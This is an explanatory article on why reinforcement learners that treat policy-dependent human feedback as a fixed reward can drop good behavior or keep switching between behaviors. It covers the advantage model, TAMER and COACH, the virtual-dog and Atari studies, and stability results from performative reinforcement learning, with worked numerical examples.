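# Failures from optimizing policy-dependent human feedback as a fixed reward

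## What does it mean for feedback to depend on the learner's current behavior?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numbers that grade its actions. A programmer usually writes the rule that produces those numbers, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. A person can instead watch the program act and give praise or criticism with a button or slider that turns approval into a number. People train animals in much the same way. A trainer teaching a puppy to sit will at first praise a clumsy half-crouch. Some weeks later, when the dog usually sits properly, the same half-crouch earns no treat, or a scolding. The trainer judges each attempt against what the dog usually does, so the response to any one action changes as the dog improves.

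Researchers call such feedback policy-dependent because a learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Problems arise when a program treats each judgment as a permanent fact about the action and then tries to maximize the praise it receives. Such a program can abandon a correct behavior, switch back and forth between two behaviors, or repeat a loop of actions that earns praise without finishing its task.

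### Reward, value and advantage

A state is the learner's situation, and an action is something it can do there. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function, written R(s, a), is a fixed rule that assigns a number to each action a in each state s, and the learner tries to maximize the sum of these numbers over time. The discount factor, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. At 0.5, a reward one step later counts half as much, and a reward two steps later counts a quarter as much. At 0, only the next reward counts, and the learner is called myopic.

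The state value V(s) is the discounted sum of reward that the learner can expect from state s onward if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the sum it can expect if it first takes action a and follows its policy afterwards. V(s) is therefore the average of the action values in that state, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The advantage is the difference between the two:

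A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

It measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average behavior in that state.

Suppose a learner at a fork can take three routes to a goal worth 10 points, with a discount factor of 0.5. The short way reaches the goal in one step, the detour in two and the long way in three. The learner makes no more choices after the first step, so the action values are 10, 5 and 2.5 however often it takes each route. Early in training it takes the long way 80 percent of the time and the detour 20 percent, which gives the fork a state value of 3. Later it takes the short way 80 percent of the time and the detour 20 percent, which raises the state value to 9.

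| First step | Action value | Advantage early (state value 3) | Advantage later (state value 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | 2.5 | −0.5 | −6.5 |
| Detour | 5 | +2 | −4 |
| Short way | 10 | +7 | +1 |

The detour is always worth 5 points, but its advantage falls from +2 to −4 as the policy changes. A reward function R(s, a) cannot represent this change because it depends only on the state and the action. Feedback like the dog trainer's also depends on the learner's current policy, so it can be written as f(s, a; policy). The trainer judges each action against a level called the baseline, which for advantage feedback is the state value of the current policy.

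A program that records only states, actions and feedback will have both +2 and −4 for the same state and action. It may treat the difference as noise and average the two to −1. That average is wrong for the early stage, when the detour deserved encouragement, and too mild for the later one. More data of the same kind would not help, because the feedback changed with the learner's behavior, which the program does not record. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey of methods for learning from people, accordingly divides models of feedback into policy-independent ones, where only the quality of the action matters, and policy-dependent ones.

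### Why a good trainer's standards move

The idea that trainers raise their standards is older than the formal model. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, pointed out that the animal-learning literature defines shaping as rewarding successive approximations of the goal behavior, so the trainer's standard changes as the learner improves. They also cited earlier reinforcement-learning research that found people are inconsistent in how they reward the programs they train. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, proposed the advantage as a model of trainers' feedback. Part of their case was that the advantage reproduces three patterns of feedback that practitioners learn to give in behavior analysis, the study of how reinforcement changes behavior.

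One pattern is diminishing returns, in which the trainer gradually reduces praise for a good action as the learner adopts it. In the fork example, when the learner takes the short way 20 percent of the time and the detour otherwise, the short way has an advantage of +4. At 80 percent its advantage is +1, and at 100 percent it is 0, because the learner's average behavior is now the same as that action. This is convenient for the trainer, who can give less and less attention without having to announce that training is over. Once the policy is optimal, every advantage is zero or negative.

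By definition, differential feedback is stronger when the improvement or deterioration is larger. Early in training, the short way receives +7 and the detour only +2, so the trainer gives the strongest feedback on the changes that matter most.

The pattern most relevant to the half-crouch is what MacGlashan and colleagues call policy shaping, in which the trainer praises an imperfect action while it is an improvement and criticizes it afterwards. In an earlier version of the paper, they derive this for a state with three actions, assuming the learner already behaves perfectly everywhere else. If the learner almost always picks the worst action, the state value is close to that action's value, so the middle action has a positive advantage. If it almost always picks the best action, the state value is close to the best action's value, and the middle action's advantage is negative. Because the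 state value changes smoothly with the policy, the sign must flip at some point between these cases. At the fork, the detour starts to draw criticism when the learner takes the short way half as often as the long way, so the learner may still be taking the long way more often than the short one when the criticism begins.

The advantages in a state sum to zero when weighted by how often the learner takes each action. A trainer who followed the formula exactly would therefore criticize as much as they praise, but people tend to praise more than they criticize. This habit is separate from feedback's dependence on the learner's behavior and has different consequences.

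### The virtual-dog experiment

A formula that matches the advice given to professional trainers may not describe what ordinary people do. Earlier studies had found that people give less feedback as training goes on, which fits diminishing returns, but bored or tired trainers would also give less. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore looked for a case where the sign of the feedback would change.

The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a small grid to a yellow goal as fast as possible without stepping on green cells. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green. An "alright" dog avoided it but took a roundabout route that began with a step left, away from the goal. A "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Participants first learned which kind of dog they had and saw an example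 of its behavior. After every step, they moved a slider whose labels ran from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The researchers coded the answers from −50 to 50, with "Do Nothing" at zero.

Each participant trained the dog for three runs, and the dog followed a script whatever feedback it got. In the first two runs its behavior was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the last run it was alright for every group. The study compares the feedback given on the first step of that last run, which was the same step in the same place for everyone.

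| Dog's earlier behavior | Condition | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Improving | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | Steady | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | Degrading | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 |

If people had scored only the quality of the step, the three groups should have given about the same score. The improving group differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01 in both comparisons), while the steady and degrading groups did not differ reliably from each other. Fatigue is a poor explanation because everyone sat through three runs, so it would have pushed scores toward zero in all three groups.

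The study supports the fairly narrow claim that people who have watched a learner do badly may reward a step that other people punish. It gives much less support to the advantage as an exact formula. A dog that has always been alright and is alright again has an advantage of zero, while a dog that falls from good to alright has a negative advantage. If feedback matched the advantage exactly, the steady group would have scored near zero and above the degrading group, but it scored below the degrading group. That reversal may be due to chance, since the two groups did not differ reliably. But the steady group's score was also clearly below zero (p < 0.01), which is harder to attribute to chance.

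Wang (2020), a coauthor of the paper, suggests in the thesis *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* that this may happen because trainers become disappointed with a learner that stays at the same level and begin to punish behavior they once accepted. Wang also concedes that the advantage function cannot represent human feedback perfectly. A simpler explanation fits the three means about as well. Participants were told to get the dog to the goal quickly, and the step they were judging led away from it. They may have always disliked that step, but added a bonus when the dog had just stopped trampling the green cells. Such feedback would still depend on the policy, but less completely than the advantage does.

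The experiment also measured only one step on one small grid, and the paper doesn't report the number of participants. Participants had heard the word "bad", "alright" or "good" before they began, so the label may partly explain the result. The result has nonetheless become the standard reference on this point. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites it as showing that human feedback is policy-dependent and better represented as an advantage than as a reward.

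### Other evidence, and other causes

A larger study found the effect in both directions. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, recruited 900 people over six trials to rate recordings of programs playing Atari games, on a scale from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). In the main comparison, which used Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout, participants rated two recordings, the second of which always showed a moderately skilled player. Those who had just seen a weak player rated the moderate one higher than the control group did, and those who had just seen an expert rated it lower. Both differences were statistically significant in all three games, with 31 to 41 people in each group after attention checks. The virtual-dog experiment did not clearly distinguish the drop after good behavior from the steady case.

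Ramesh and colleagues instead attribute their result to a contrast effect, a known perceptual error in which one performance distorts the judgment of the next, as happens with judges at sports competitions. Their participants scored whole games, and the effect could appear without any teaching strategy. It also seems to require a visible difference in skill. In Pong, the effect was no longer significant when the target player came from a late stage of training and looked much like the expert. The cause makes little difference to the program that receives the score, but it matters to anyone who hopes to correct the feedback, because instructions might change a deliberate strategy more easily than a habit of perception.

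The trainer's view of the learner can also matter when feedback takes the form of a choice between two recordings. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, model such choices as comparisons of advantage under the policy that the judge believes the learner to have. Their illustration is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is the better choice for an expert driver and a bad one for a clumsy driver, who may go over the edge later on. Here the policy matters through the action value, which depends on what the learner will do next, as well as through the baseline. (At the fork this could not happen, because no choices remained after the first step.)

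In one test of whether beliefs about the learner shape preferences, some participants watched a video of a simulated car driving safely, and others watched it drift across lanes and crash. Both groups then chose between faster and more cautious driving. People who had seen the crashes leaned more toward caution. The effect was small, with 46 people per group, and neither group differed reliably from a third that had seen no video. The analysis also included only answers that participants had given with extremely high confidence. The result is some evidence that beliefs about the learner shape preferences, but not strong evidence.

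Inconsistent feedback alone doesn't show that people's standards changed. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) presents recordings from 50 people who gave feedback on three computer games, where nearly identical stretches of play received very different scores at different moments. Changing standards could produce that pattern, but so could slow reactions or wandering attention. The virtual-dog and Atari experiments are more informative because the researchers controlled what people had seen beforehand.

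All these studies concern the learner's behavior as the trainer sees it. Trainers cannot see the learner's action probabilities during training, so they have to estimate its policy from a few recent actions. Two trainers who watched different parts of the same training session could reasonably give the same action opposite scores.

### What a learner does with the number

Policy-dependent feedback affects a program differently depending on how the program uses it. Suppose a trainer sends +3 after an action, and the step size, which sets how far one piece of feedback can move the program's estimates, is 0.2.

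Q-learning is a standard method for maximizing long-run reward. The program estimates an action value for every action in every state. When the trainer gives a reward, the program adds the discounted value of the best action available in the next state, then moves its old estimate part of the way toward the total. Suppose the reward is 3, the old estimate is 2, the discount factor is 0.9 and the best next value is 4. The total is 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6, and if the program moves a fifth of the way, the estimate rises from 2 to 2.92. The program then tends to choose the action with the highest estimate. An action can therefore score well because it leads to states where the trainer gives more praise, even if the trainer rated the action itself poorly. If the trainer does nothing and the program records a zero, Q-learning treats it as a reward of zero.

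TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, does not look ahead in this way. It picks the action with the highest predicted feedback, on the assumption that the trainer has already weighed the long-term consequences. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes how the program fits a model of the trainer's feedback, correcting each prediction by a fraction of its error. In the simplest case, with one stored prediction per action and a fraction of 0.2, feedback of 3 raises a prediction of 2 to 2.2. The program skips the update when the feedback is zero, since the trainer may have stopped watching. Knox and Stone expected the trainer's standards to rise as the program improved, though they had not tested this in their own experiments, and so called for a model that can keep adjusting to new data. But the model's inputs are only the state and the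 action, not the policy, so it can follow a changing standard only by overwriting its earlier predictions. MacGlashan and colleagues used a simpler rule in their own simulations of TAMER, adding 0.2 times the feedback to the stored number without subtracting the prediction. Under that rule, the same feedback raises the 2 to 2.6, and positive feedback can never lower a prediction. Results from those simulations therefore do not necessarily apply to the original method.

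A policy-gradient learner directly changes the settings that determine the probability of each action, without storing a forecast of praise. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the method that MacGlashan and colleagues propose, is of this type. After each action, the program works out which change in the settings would make that action more likely, multiplies the change by the feedback and the step size, and divides by the action's current probability so that rarely tried actions are not neglected. Suppose two actions are equally likely at first, and probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the settings, as is common. Feedback of +3 raises the chosen action's probability from 50 to about 65 percent, and −3 would lower it to about 35. Silence leaves the policy unchanged, and even faint praise makes the praised action more likely. COACH thus treats the trainer's feedback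 as an estimate of the current policy's advantage, which is safe because the updates improve the policy on average when the estimate is right.

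## Why does a learner drop good behavior when praise fades?

In the fork example, a learner can give up its best behavior. Early in training, when the learner usually takes the long way, the trainer gives the detour +2. Later, when the learner takes the short way 80 percent of the time, the short way earns only +1. A program that stores these two numbers and picks the larger one will leave the short way, worth 10 points, and go back to the detour, worth 5. Both judgments were right when the trainer gave them, but the program is wrong to compare judgments from different stages of training.

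### Scores from different stages of training

Consider a state where the learner makes a single choice, so that each action a has a fixed value Q(a). Suppose the trainer's feedback is exactly the advantage. At time t the trainer sends

feedback = Q(a) − V(t)

where V(t) is the baseline at that time. The program keeps one score per action. After each step it updates only the score of the action it took, because the trainer judged no other. If the score is the plain average of the feedback so far, then

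stored score of a = Q(a) − average baseline at the times the learner tried a

An improving learner takes bad actions mostly early and good actions mostly late. The baseline rises as the learner takes good actions more often, so their scores are reduced more. The program ranks a worse action above a better one whenever their average baselines differ by more than their values. This happens at the fork, where the baselines of 3 and 9 differ by 6 and the values of 5 and 10 differ by 5. If the learner tried every action equally often at every stage, the average baseline would be the same for every action. All the scores would then be too low by the same amount, and the best action would still rank first.

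In a simpler case, the learner has a worthless action, a middling action and a good action, worth 0, 1 and 2 respectively. At first it nearly always takes the worthless action, so the baseline is about 0 and the middling action earns +1. Later it takes the good action 90 percent of the time and the worthless action the other 10 percent, so the baseline is 1.8. Suppose the baseline also averages 1.8 over all the times the learner tries the good action.

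| Action | Value | Average baseline when tried | Stored score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Good | 2 | 1.8 | +0.2 |

The program now ranks the middling action first. More practice widens the gap, because the good action's advantage shrinks toward zero as the learner adopts it, and each new judgment lowers that action's average feedback further. The middling action's average stays at +1 as long as the learner doesn't take it.

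Knox and Stone found in 2009 that TAMER could learn their tasks without deliberately trying low-scoring actions. A good trainer criticizes an unwanted action until its score drops below another's, and the program then switches by itself. This avoids many wasted moves, but the program rarely rechecks old scores, so an outdated one can last a long time.

The failure occurs even though the learner chooses only by the next judgment and does not look ahead. It can also occur without an overly generous trainer, because the ranking can still reverse under exact advantages, which contain as much criticism as praise.

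*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason why a learner like TAMER should cope with fading praise. The action with the highest advantage is always the right one to pick, however much the numbers have changed, because at any given time the trainer subtracts the same baseline from every action, which leaves their order unchanged. This argument assumes that the program learns the changing function, which would take an up-to-date score for every action, including those it has stopped taking. A program that updates only the scores of actions it takes cannot guarantee that.

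Shah and colleagues write that nobody knows precisely how TAMER responds to advantage feedback, and the experiments are mixed. TAMER had difficulty with it in their test, which used ten runs of 150 episodes each on a 10-by-10 grid. They note that TAMER did well in simulations by MacGlashan and colleagues. In those simulations, the median run caught up after about ten episodes, but 29 percent of the runs never improved in 100 episodes. The simulations used the simplified rule under which praise can never lower a score, so fading praise cannot have lowered the scores in the failed runs.

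### A robot that stopped staying

MacGlashan and colleagues built a scenario to show how praise can remove the behavior it is meant to reward. They used TAMER to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it could see a pink ball, and to drive forward if it could see only a cylinder.

The trainers first showed the robot the ball alone and rewarded it for staying with many rapid button presses, which added up to a large signal. Next they showed it the cylinder alone and trained it to drive forward. Then they put both objects in view, and the robot correctly stayed. They rewarded this with a single button press, and the robot drove forward.

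The explanation lies in the way TAMER corrects each prediction by a fraction of its error:

new prediction = old prediction + step size × (feedback − old prediction)

Suppose the prediction is 10 for staying and 3 for driving forward, the step size is 0.5, and each new reward for staying is +1. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the robot.)

| Rewards for staying | Prediction for staying | Prediction for forward | Action chosen next |
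|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | Stay |
| 1 | 5.5 | 3 | Stay |
| 2 | 3.25 | 3 | Stay |
| 3 | 2.125 | 3 | Forward |

The trainer means +1 as approval, but the program was predicting 10, so it records an error of −9. After n such rewards the prediction for staying is 1 + 9 × 0.5ⁿ, which drops below 3 at the third reward. Praise smaller than the current prediction lowers that prediction, but it changes the robot's choice only if the prediction for some other action is higher than the new praise. If the prediction for driving forward had been 0.5 instead of 3, the prediction for staying would have approached 1 and the robot would have stayed put however many times the trainer pressed the button.

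The real robot switched after one press, possibly because a single press could cause many updates. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, and its version of TAMER spread each press over the roughly 18 decisions made 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, so each update was toward a small fraction of a point. Rapid presses landed on many of the same decisions and added up, which would explain how the first lesson produced such a high prediction.

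The researchers write that the robot consistently unlearned the behavior in this scenario, but they don't say how many times they ran it. They also chose the weak reward on purpose. The scenario therefore shows that this can happen, but it is little evidence of how often it would happen with ordinary trainers. The arithmetic is the same whether praise is weak because the trainer's standards have risen, because the trainer is tired, or because a researcher chose a weak reward.

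### Interference between similar situations

Nobody had rewarded the robot for driving forward with a ball in view, so that action's high score must have come from the cylinder lesson. The program predicted feedback from features of the camera image, and when both objects were in view, both lessons contributed to the prediction. Researchers call it interference when feedback in one situation changes the predictions in another.

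Interference is a rival explanation for forgetting in general. The TurtleBot also tended to lose earlier lessons after learning new ones, and MacGlashan and colleagues suspect that new feedback in similar situations had changed what the program was being trained to predict. This could happen even if the trainer's praise never faded. If the program learns that driving forward is good near a cylinder, its score for driving forward may rise in other scenes too, and could exceed another action's unchanged score.

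Unlearning can also happen without interference. In the derivation above, each action has its own score, so feedback on one action can't change another's score, yet the ranking still reverses. The competing score can come from the same state, if the trainer once praised an imperfect action that was an improvement at the time. The virtual-dog experiment suggests that people do give such praise.

Both causes were at work in the stay-and-forward scenario. The weak reward lowered the score for staying, and the cylinder lesson gave the competing action a score that staying then fell below. A robot's forgetting therefore does not show that fading praise was responsible, unless the researchers also prevented interference from other situations.

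### What the program does with silence

Praise can also stop entirely, and then the outcome depends on how the algorithm treats steps without feedback. The 2009 version of TAMER skips them, so the behavior stays as it was. Faint praise still does harm, so a trainer who stops giving feedback does less damage than one who keeps giving an occasional mild reward.

Other versions record a zero when the trainer gives no feedback. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) used both rules. Its models for mountain car, a task in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top, learned only when the trainer had given feedback. In its grid world, where people taught a simulated robot to find water, each step started with a label of 0. The program added any feedback that arrived in time, then learned from the label even if it was still 0.

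Under the second rule, silence alone weakens a behavior. The grid-world program used a step size of 0.2, so each silent step would cut a separately stored prediction by a fifth. A prediction of 10 would drop to 8, then 6.4, and after six silent steps to about 2.6, below the 3 for driving forward in the earlier example. The grid-world program made a decision every 0.8 seconds, and at that pace a robot staying still would lose the behavior in under five seconds.

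Recording silence as zero reward suits some trainers. A person might reward every step toward the goal and deliberately withhold reward for all others. If the program skipped the silent steps, it would miss this trainer's signal that those steps were wrong, and a wrong action that had once received praise would keep its high score. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, SABL, another method for learning from human feedback, deals with this by estimating how often a given trainer gives explicit praise or criticism. Even that may not be enough if the meaning of silence changes during training. Silence may mean at first that the learner has done nothing worth rewarding, and by the end that everything is fine.

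Silence also limits what the original TAMER experiments can show. Knox and Stone had nine people train a program to play Tetris, and most stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve its play further. The program skipped steps without feedback, so its strategy then stopped changing. Knox and Stone report that TAMER clearly did not unlearn in Tetris, unlike the other methods of its kind, but they note in a footnote that this claim rests on training by one of the authors and not necessarily on the participants, who had usually stopped by then. For most participants, the experiment did not test what happens when a trainer keeps watching a competent program and praises it less and less.

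### Do trainers really praise less over time?

The richest early record comes from Cobot, a program that interacted with people in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world. Every few minutes, Cobot suggested a topic, introduced two users or started a word game, and users could reward or punish it. It took 63,123 such actions in five months, and 254 users gave feedback on 3,171 of them.

Cobot learned what its most devoted users wanted even as its average reward fell over time, which is normally a sign that a reinforcement learner is failing. The most active of these users gave feedback 594 times and liked "roll calls", a game in which people chime in to agree with a statement. Cobot's policy for that user came to choose roll calls 99 percent of the time, while the user sent less and less feedback. The total number of rewards and punishments combined also fell, so the decline was not just a shift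 from praise to criticism.

Cobot's developers offered two reasons why users' feedback tapered off. Users' tastes changed as the novelty wore off, and satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding correct behavior or to punish an occasional mistake. The second reason is close to diminishing returns, and Knox and Stone cited Cobot as evidence that a trainer's feedback changes over time. Cobot still learned policies that matched its active users' preferences while their feedback was declining, so it is not an example of unlearning.

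MacGlashan and colleagues list Cobot among the earlier studies of tapering feedback that fatigue could also explain. In another study on their list, *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had students train TAMER programs to play Tetris and tracked how often the students gave feedback in blocks of 80 moves. The researchers mainly expected that people who knew they were teaching would cut their feedback sharply once the program played reasonably well. They told 27 students that the program was learning from them and 30 that they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often throughout, and the researchers' analysis favored "no difference" by more than four to one. Any tapering did not depend on people seeing themselves as teachers, which is some evidence against the idea that it is a deliberate training strategy.

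Their second experiment weakly suggests that some trainers go silent because they are content, not because they are tired. For some students, the program made worse moves whenever their feedback became less frequent. For others, it always made the move it rated best. The extra mistakes should prompt satisfied trainers to start giving feedback again but have little effect on tired ones. Across all the students, the frequency of feedback did not differ significantly. The researchers then looked only at students whose programs had learned to play well, since a deliberate mistake hardly stands out if the program plays badly anyway. In this smaller set, the program that reacted to lapses in feedback received more of it, but with 10 students against 16, the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

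Feedback can also decline without the trainer tiring or changing standards. Suppose a trainer criticizes every bad move and praises one good move in five. As bad moves become rarer, total feedback falls, even though the trainer responds to any particular move just as before. Researchers cannot rule this out by counting button presses. They have to compare responses to the same action, as the virtual-dog experiment did.

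Under the fixed-habit explanation, the average feedback for a good action never falls, so there is no fading praise to cause unlearning. Fatigue and rising standards both weaken the praise for a good action, so a program that stores predictions will lower its prediction for that action. If the learner then slips back into a worse behavior, a trainer with high standards will criticize it, but a tired one may not, so fatigue could do more lasting damage.

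### Does it help to give recent feedback more weight?

Knox and Stone expected trainers' standards to change, and they suggest giving recent feedback more weight. Their programs do this by making small corrections to their predictions, so each new judgment reduces the influence of older ones.

The problem is that "recent" here refers to the number of updates to an action's score, not elapsed time. In this example, the middling action again has a stored score of +1, and the table tracks the good action from its first try. The baseline starts at 0 and rises as the trainer gets used to better behavior. The last two columns compare a plain average with a score that moves halfway toward each new judgment.

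| Try of the good action | Baseline | Feedback | Plain average | Recent feedback weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.6 | +0.4 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.9 | +0.1 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

Both programs adopt the good action at first, and both would later drop it for the middling one. The program that gives more weight to recent feedback switches after the third try, one try earlier than the other, because it discounts the strong early praise faster. The praise for the middling action is even older, but it keeps its full weight because no newer feedback on that action has replaced it.

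Giving recent feedback extra weight makes the learner abandon the good action sooner, but it can also help the learner return sooner after it has gone back to the middling action. With the baseline at 1.6, the trainer now responds to the middling action with −0.6. A score that moves halfway toward each judgment falls from 1 to 0.2 in one update, well below the good action's 0.95, so the learner returns to the good action. A plain average of ten earlier scores of +1 would fall only to about 0.85.

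## When does the learner settle, and when does it keep switching?

A learner that slips back to the middling action receives criticism and returns to the good one. It may then stay there, or the praise may fade again and cause another slip. The outcome depends on a loop in which the learner's policy changes the feedback, the feedback changes the stored scores, and the scores change the policy. A fixed reward function would break this loop because the policy would no longer change the feedback.

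### A trainer who compares each action with the last

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between a good action worth 1 and a bad action worth 0. The trainer compares each action with the one before it. A change from bad to good gets +1, a change from good to bad gets −1, and a repeat gets 0. The learner stores only the latest feedback for each action as that action's score. It greedily picks the action with the higher score and breaks ties with a coin toss. Both scores start at 0, and the learner has just taken the bad action.

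| Step | Action | Feedback | Score of good action | Score of bad action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good (coin toss) | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Bad (coin toss) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Good | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 and later | Good | 0 | 0 | −1 |

At step 2 the learner repeats the good action and receives a reward of 0, which replaces the earlier praise. The actions' scores are then tied, which allows the lapse at step 3. The learner can lapse this way only once, because the −1 stays on record and the good action's score never falls below 0.

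If the trainer still praises improvement but never punishes, a change from good to bad earns 0. The bad action's score then never falls below 0, and both scores keep returning to 0. After any step, the learner is in one of three states.

| Latest step | Share of steps | Score of good action | Score of bad action | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | x | 0 | 0 | Coin toss |
| Good, after bad | y | 1 | 0 | Good |
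| Good, after good | z | 0 | 0 | Coin toss |

In the long run, half of the coin tosses after a bad step lead to "good, after bad", so y = x/2. Half of the tosses in each tied state lead to a bad step, so x = x/2 + z/2, which means x = z. The shares add up to 1, so x = 0.4, y = 0.2 and z = 0.4. The learner therefore keeps taking the bad action 40 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 50 percent it would get by ignoring the trainer and tossing a coin at every step.

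The switching requires both the moving standard and the missing punishment. If the trainer never punished but gave +1 for every good action, the learner would stay with the good action from its first try. The switching also depends on how the learner updates its scores. A learner that made no update on steps without feedback would keep the good action's score at 1 and settle. A learner that moved each score halfway toward the latest feedback would also settle, because the good action's score would shrink from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 without reaching zero. But the margin would soon be so small that one misplaced reward could reverse the ranking.

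### If the trainer re-judged every action at once

If the trainer judged both actions afresh after every step, including the one the learner did not take, both judgments would share one baseline and the good action would always score 1 point higher. The single lapse in the example with punishment happens only because the learner compares scores given at different times.

Fresh judgments only partly solve the problem if the trainer never punishes. After a good step the baseline is 1, so the good action gets 0, and the bad action also gets 0 because the trainer withholds the −1. The learner can't tell the two apart and chooses each half the time. After a bad step the baseline is 0 and the good action gets +1, so the learner returns to it. In the long run the learner takes the bad action a third of the time, compared with 40 percent when it relied on old scores.

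### Q-learning under advantage feedback

Because Q-learning looks ahead, an outdated score in one state can also distort the scores of the states leading to it. The usual convergence proofs for Q-learning assume a reward that doesn't depend on the policy. Shah and colleagues point out that the policy and the reward have to converge together, and they have no proof that this happens when the feedback is the advantage.

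In their simulations, Q-learning nonetheless appeared to converge to good behavior under advantage feedback, on the same 10-by-10 grid where TAMER had difficulty. One reason may be that an advantage indicates which way a value should change, even though it is not a fixed reward. But the simulations used only this one small grid, with computed advantages instead of feedback from a human trainer.

Shah and colleagues conjecture that carefully lowering the learning rate, the step size for each update, could stabilize the process. If the scores change slowly, so does the policy, and the feedback has time to adjust. But lowering the rate too fast can leave a worse action with the highest score for a long time. This can happen when the step size for an action is one divided by the number of times the learner has tried it, which makes the score a plain average of all past feedback. In August 2026,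 *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* still described the relationship between the speed at which rewards adapt and the stability of the learner as unresolved.

### Where a learner can settle

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies the loop in a more general setting, where the environment reacts to the policy a learner deploys. For example, users may change their habits in response to a recommender system. The policy can affect both the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A trainer whose standards change with the policy is a special case where only the rewards react.

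A policy is performatively stable if it is the best response to the rewards and transitions it brings about. This means that no other policy would earn more if the environment were frozen as it is under that policy. A learner that treats the current rewards as fixed then has no reason to change.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves that Q-learning-type learners can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one under which no other action is better than those the policy picks. The proof assumes that the learner eventually picks its highest-scoring actions almost always, and that its scores become accurate if its policy settles. If the learner stayed on a policy that wasn't ratifiable, a better action would eventually score highest, and the learner would switch to it.

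This result narrows the question that Shah and colleagues left open. Under exact advantage feedback, the feedback on a policy's own actions averages zero in every state. If the policy is not optimal, some action in some state has a positive advantage, and a learner with accurate scores would switch to it, so only optimal policies are stable. If Q-learning keeps trying every action and settles under exact advantages, it therefore settles on an optimal policy, but it is still unknown whether it always settles.

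For rewards that depend on the policy in other ways, the learner may never settle. Bell and colleagues give the example of a traveler choosing between two cities while Death, who can predict the traveler's policy, tends to go to the city the traveler is more likely to choose. The more often the traveler chooses a city, the worse that choice becomes, so the only stable policy is to choose each city half the time. An epsilon-greedy learner takes its highest-scoring action except for occasional random tries, so it never chooses the two cities equally often and cannot settle.

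When the learner repeatedly faces a single choice between actions of fixed value, a moving baseline cannot make it keep switching, because the baseline never changes which action is better. The learner could keep switching if the trainer grew bored with its most frequent action and praised the alternative.

Bell and colleagues also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copied the learner's action probabilities. A loss subtracted ten times as much reward as a win added. The epsilon-greedy learner scored each action by the plain average of its past rewards. In all five runs shown, it kept switching between actions, and each phase lasted longer than the one before. The researchers have not proved that the switching never ends. Still, taking a plain average is equivalent to using a steadily falling learning rate, so lowering the rate does not by itself guarantee that a learner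 will settle.

### When repeated retraining reaches a stable policy

In repeated retraining, a learner deploys a policy, records the resulting rewards and transitions, and finds the best policy for them as if they were fixed. It then deploys the new policy and starts again. Mandal and colleagues prove that this process converges if the environment reacts gradually and the learner pays a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. The weight of the penalty, λ, must satisfy

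λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p limit how strongly the rewards and transitions react to a change in behavior.

The two-action example shows how demanding this condition is. Suppose the feedback is the exact advantage, with one state and a discount factor of 0. The transitions never change, so ε_p is 0, and the rewards change as much as the behavior does, so ε_r is 1. The penalty weight must then be above 24. With a weight of 24, the best policy takes the good action with probability 1/2 + 1/48, or about 52 percent of the time, so a learner that met the condition would hardly learn the task. The condition guarantees convergence but is far from necessary here. Without any penalty, retraining on fresh judgments of both actions would reach the good action in one round, because its advantage is always 1 higher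 than the other action's.

Without such conditions, retraining may never settle. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall an example from *Performative Prediction* (2020), which introduced the idea of stability for forecasts that influence what they predict. The forecast is a number from 0 to 1. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. A forecaster that retrains on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Averaging settles the forecasts in this example. If the forecaster starts at 0 and then predicts the average of all outcomes so far, its forecasts run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching 1/2.

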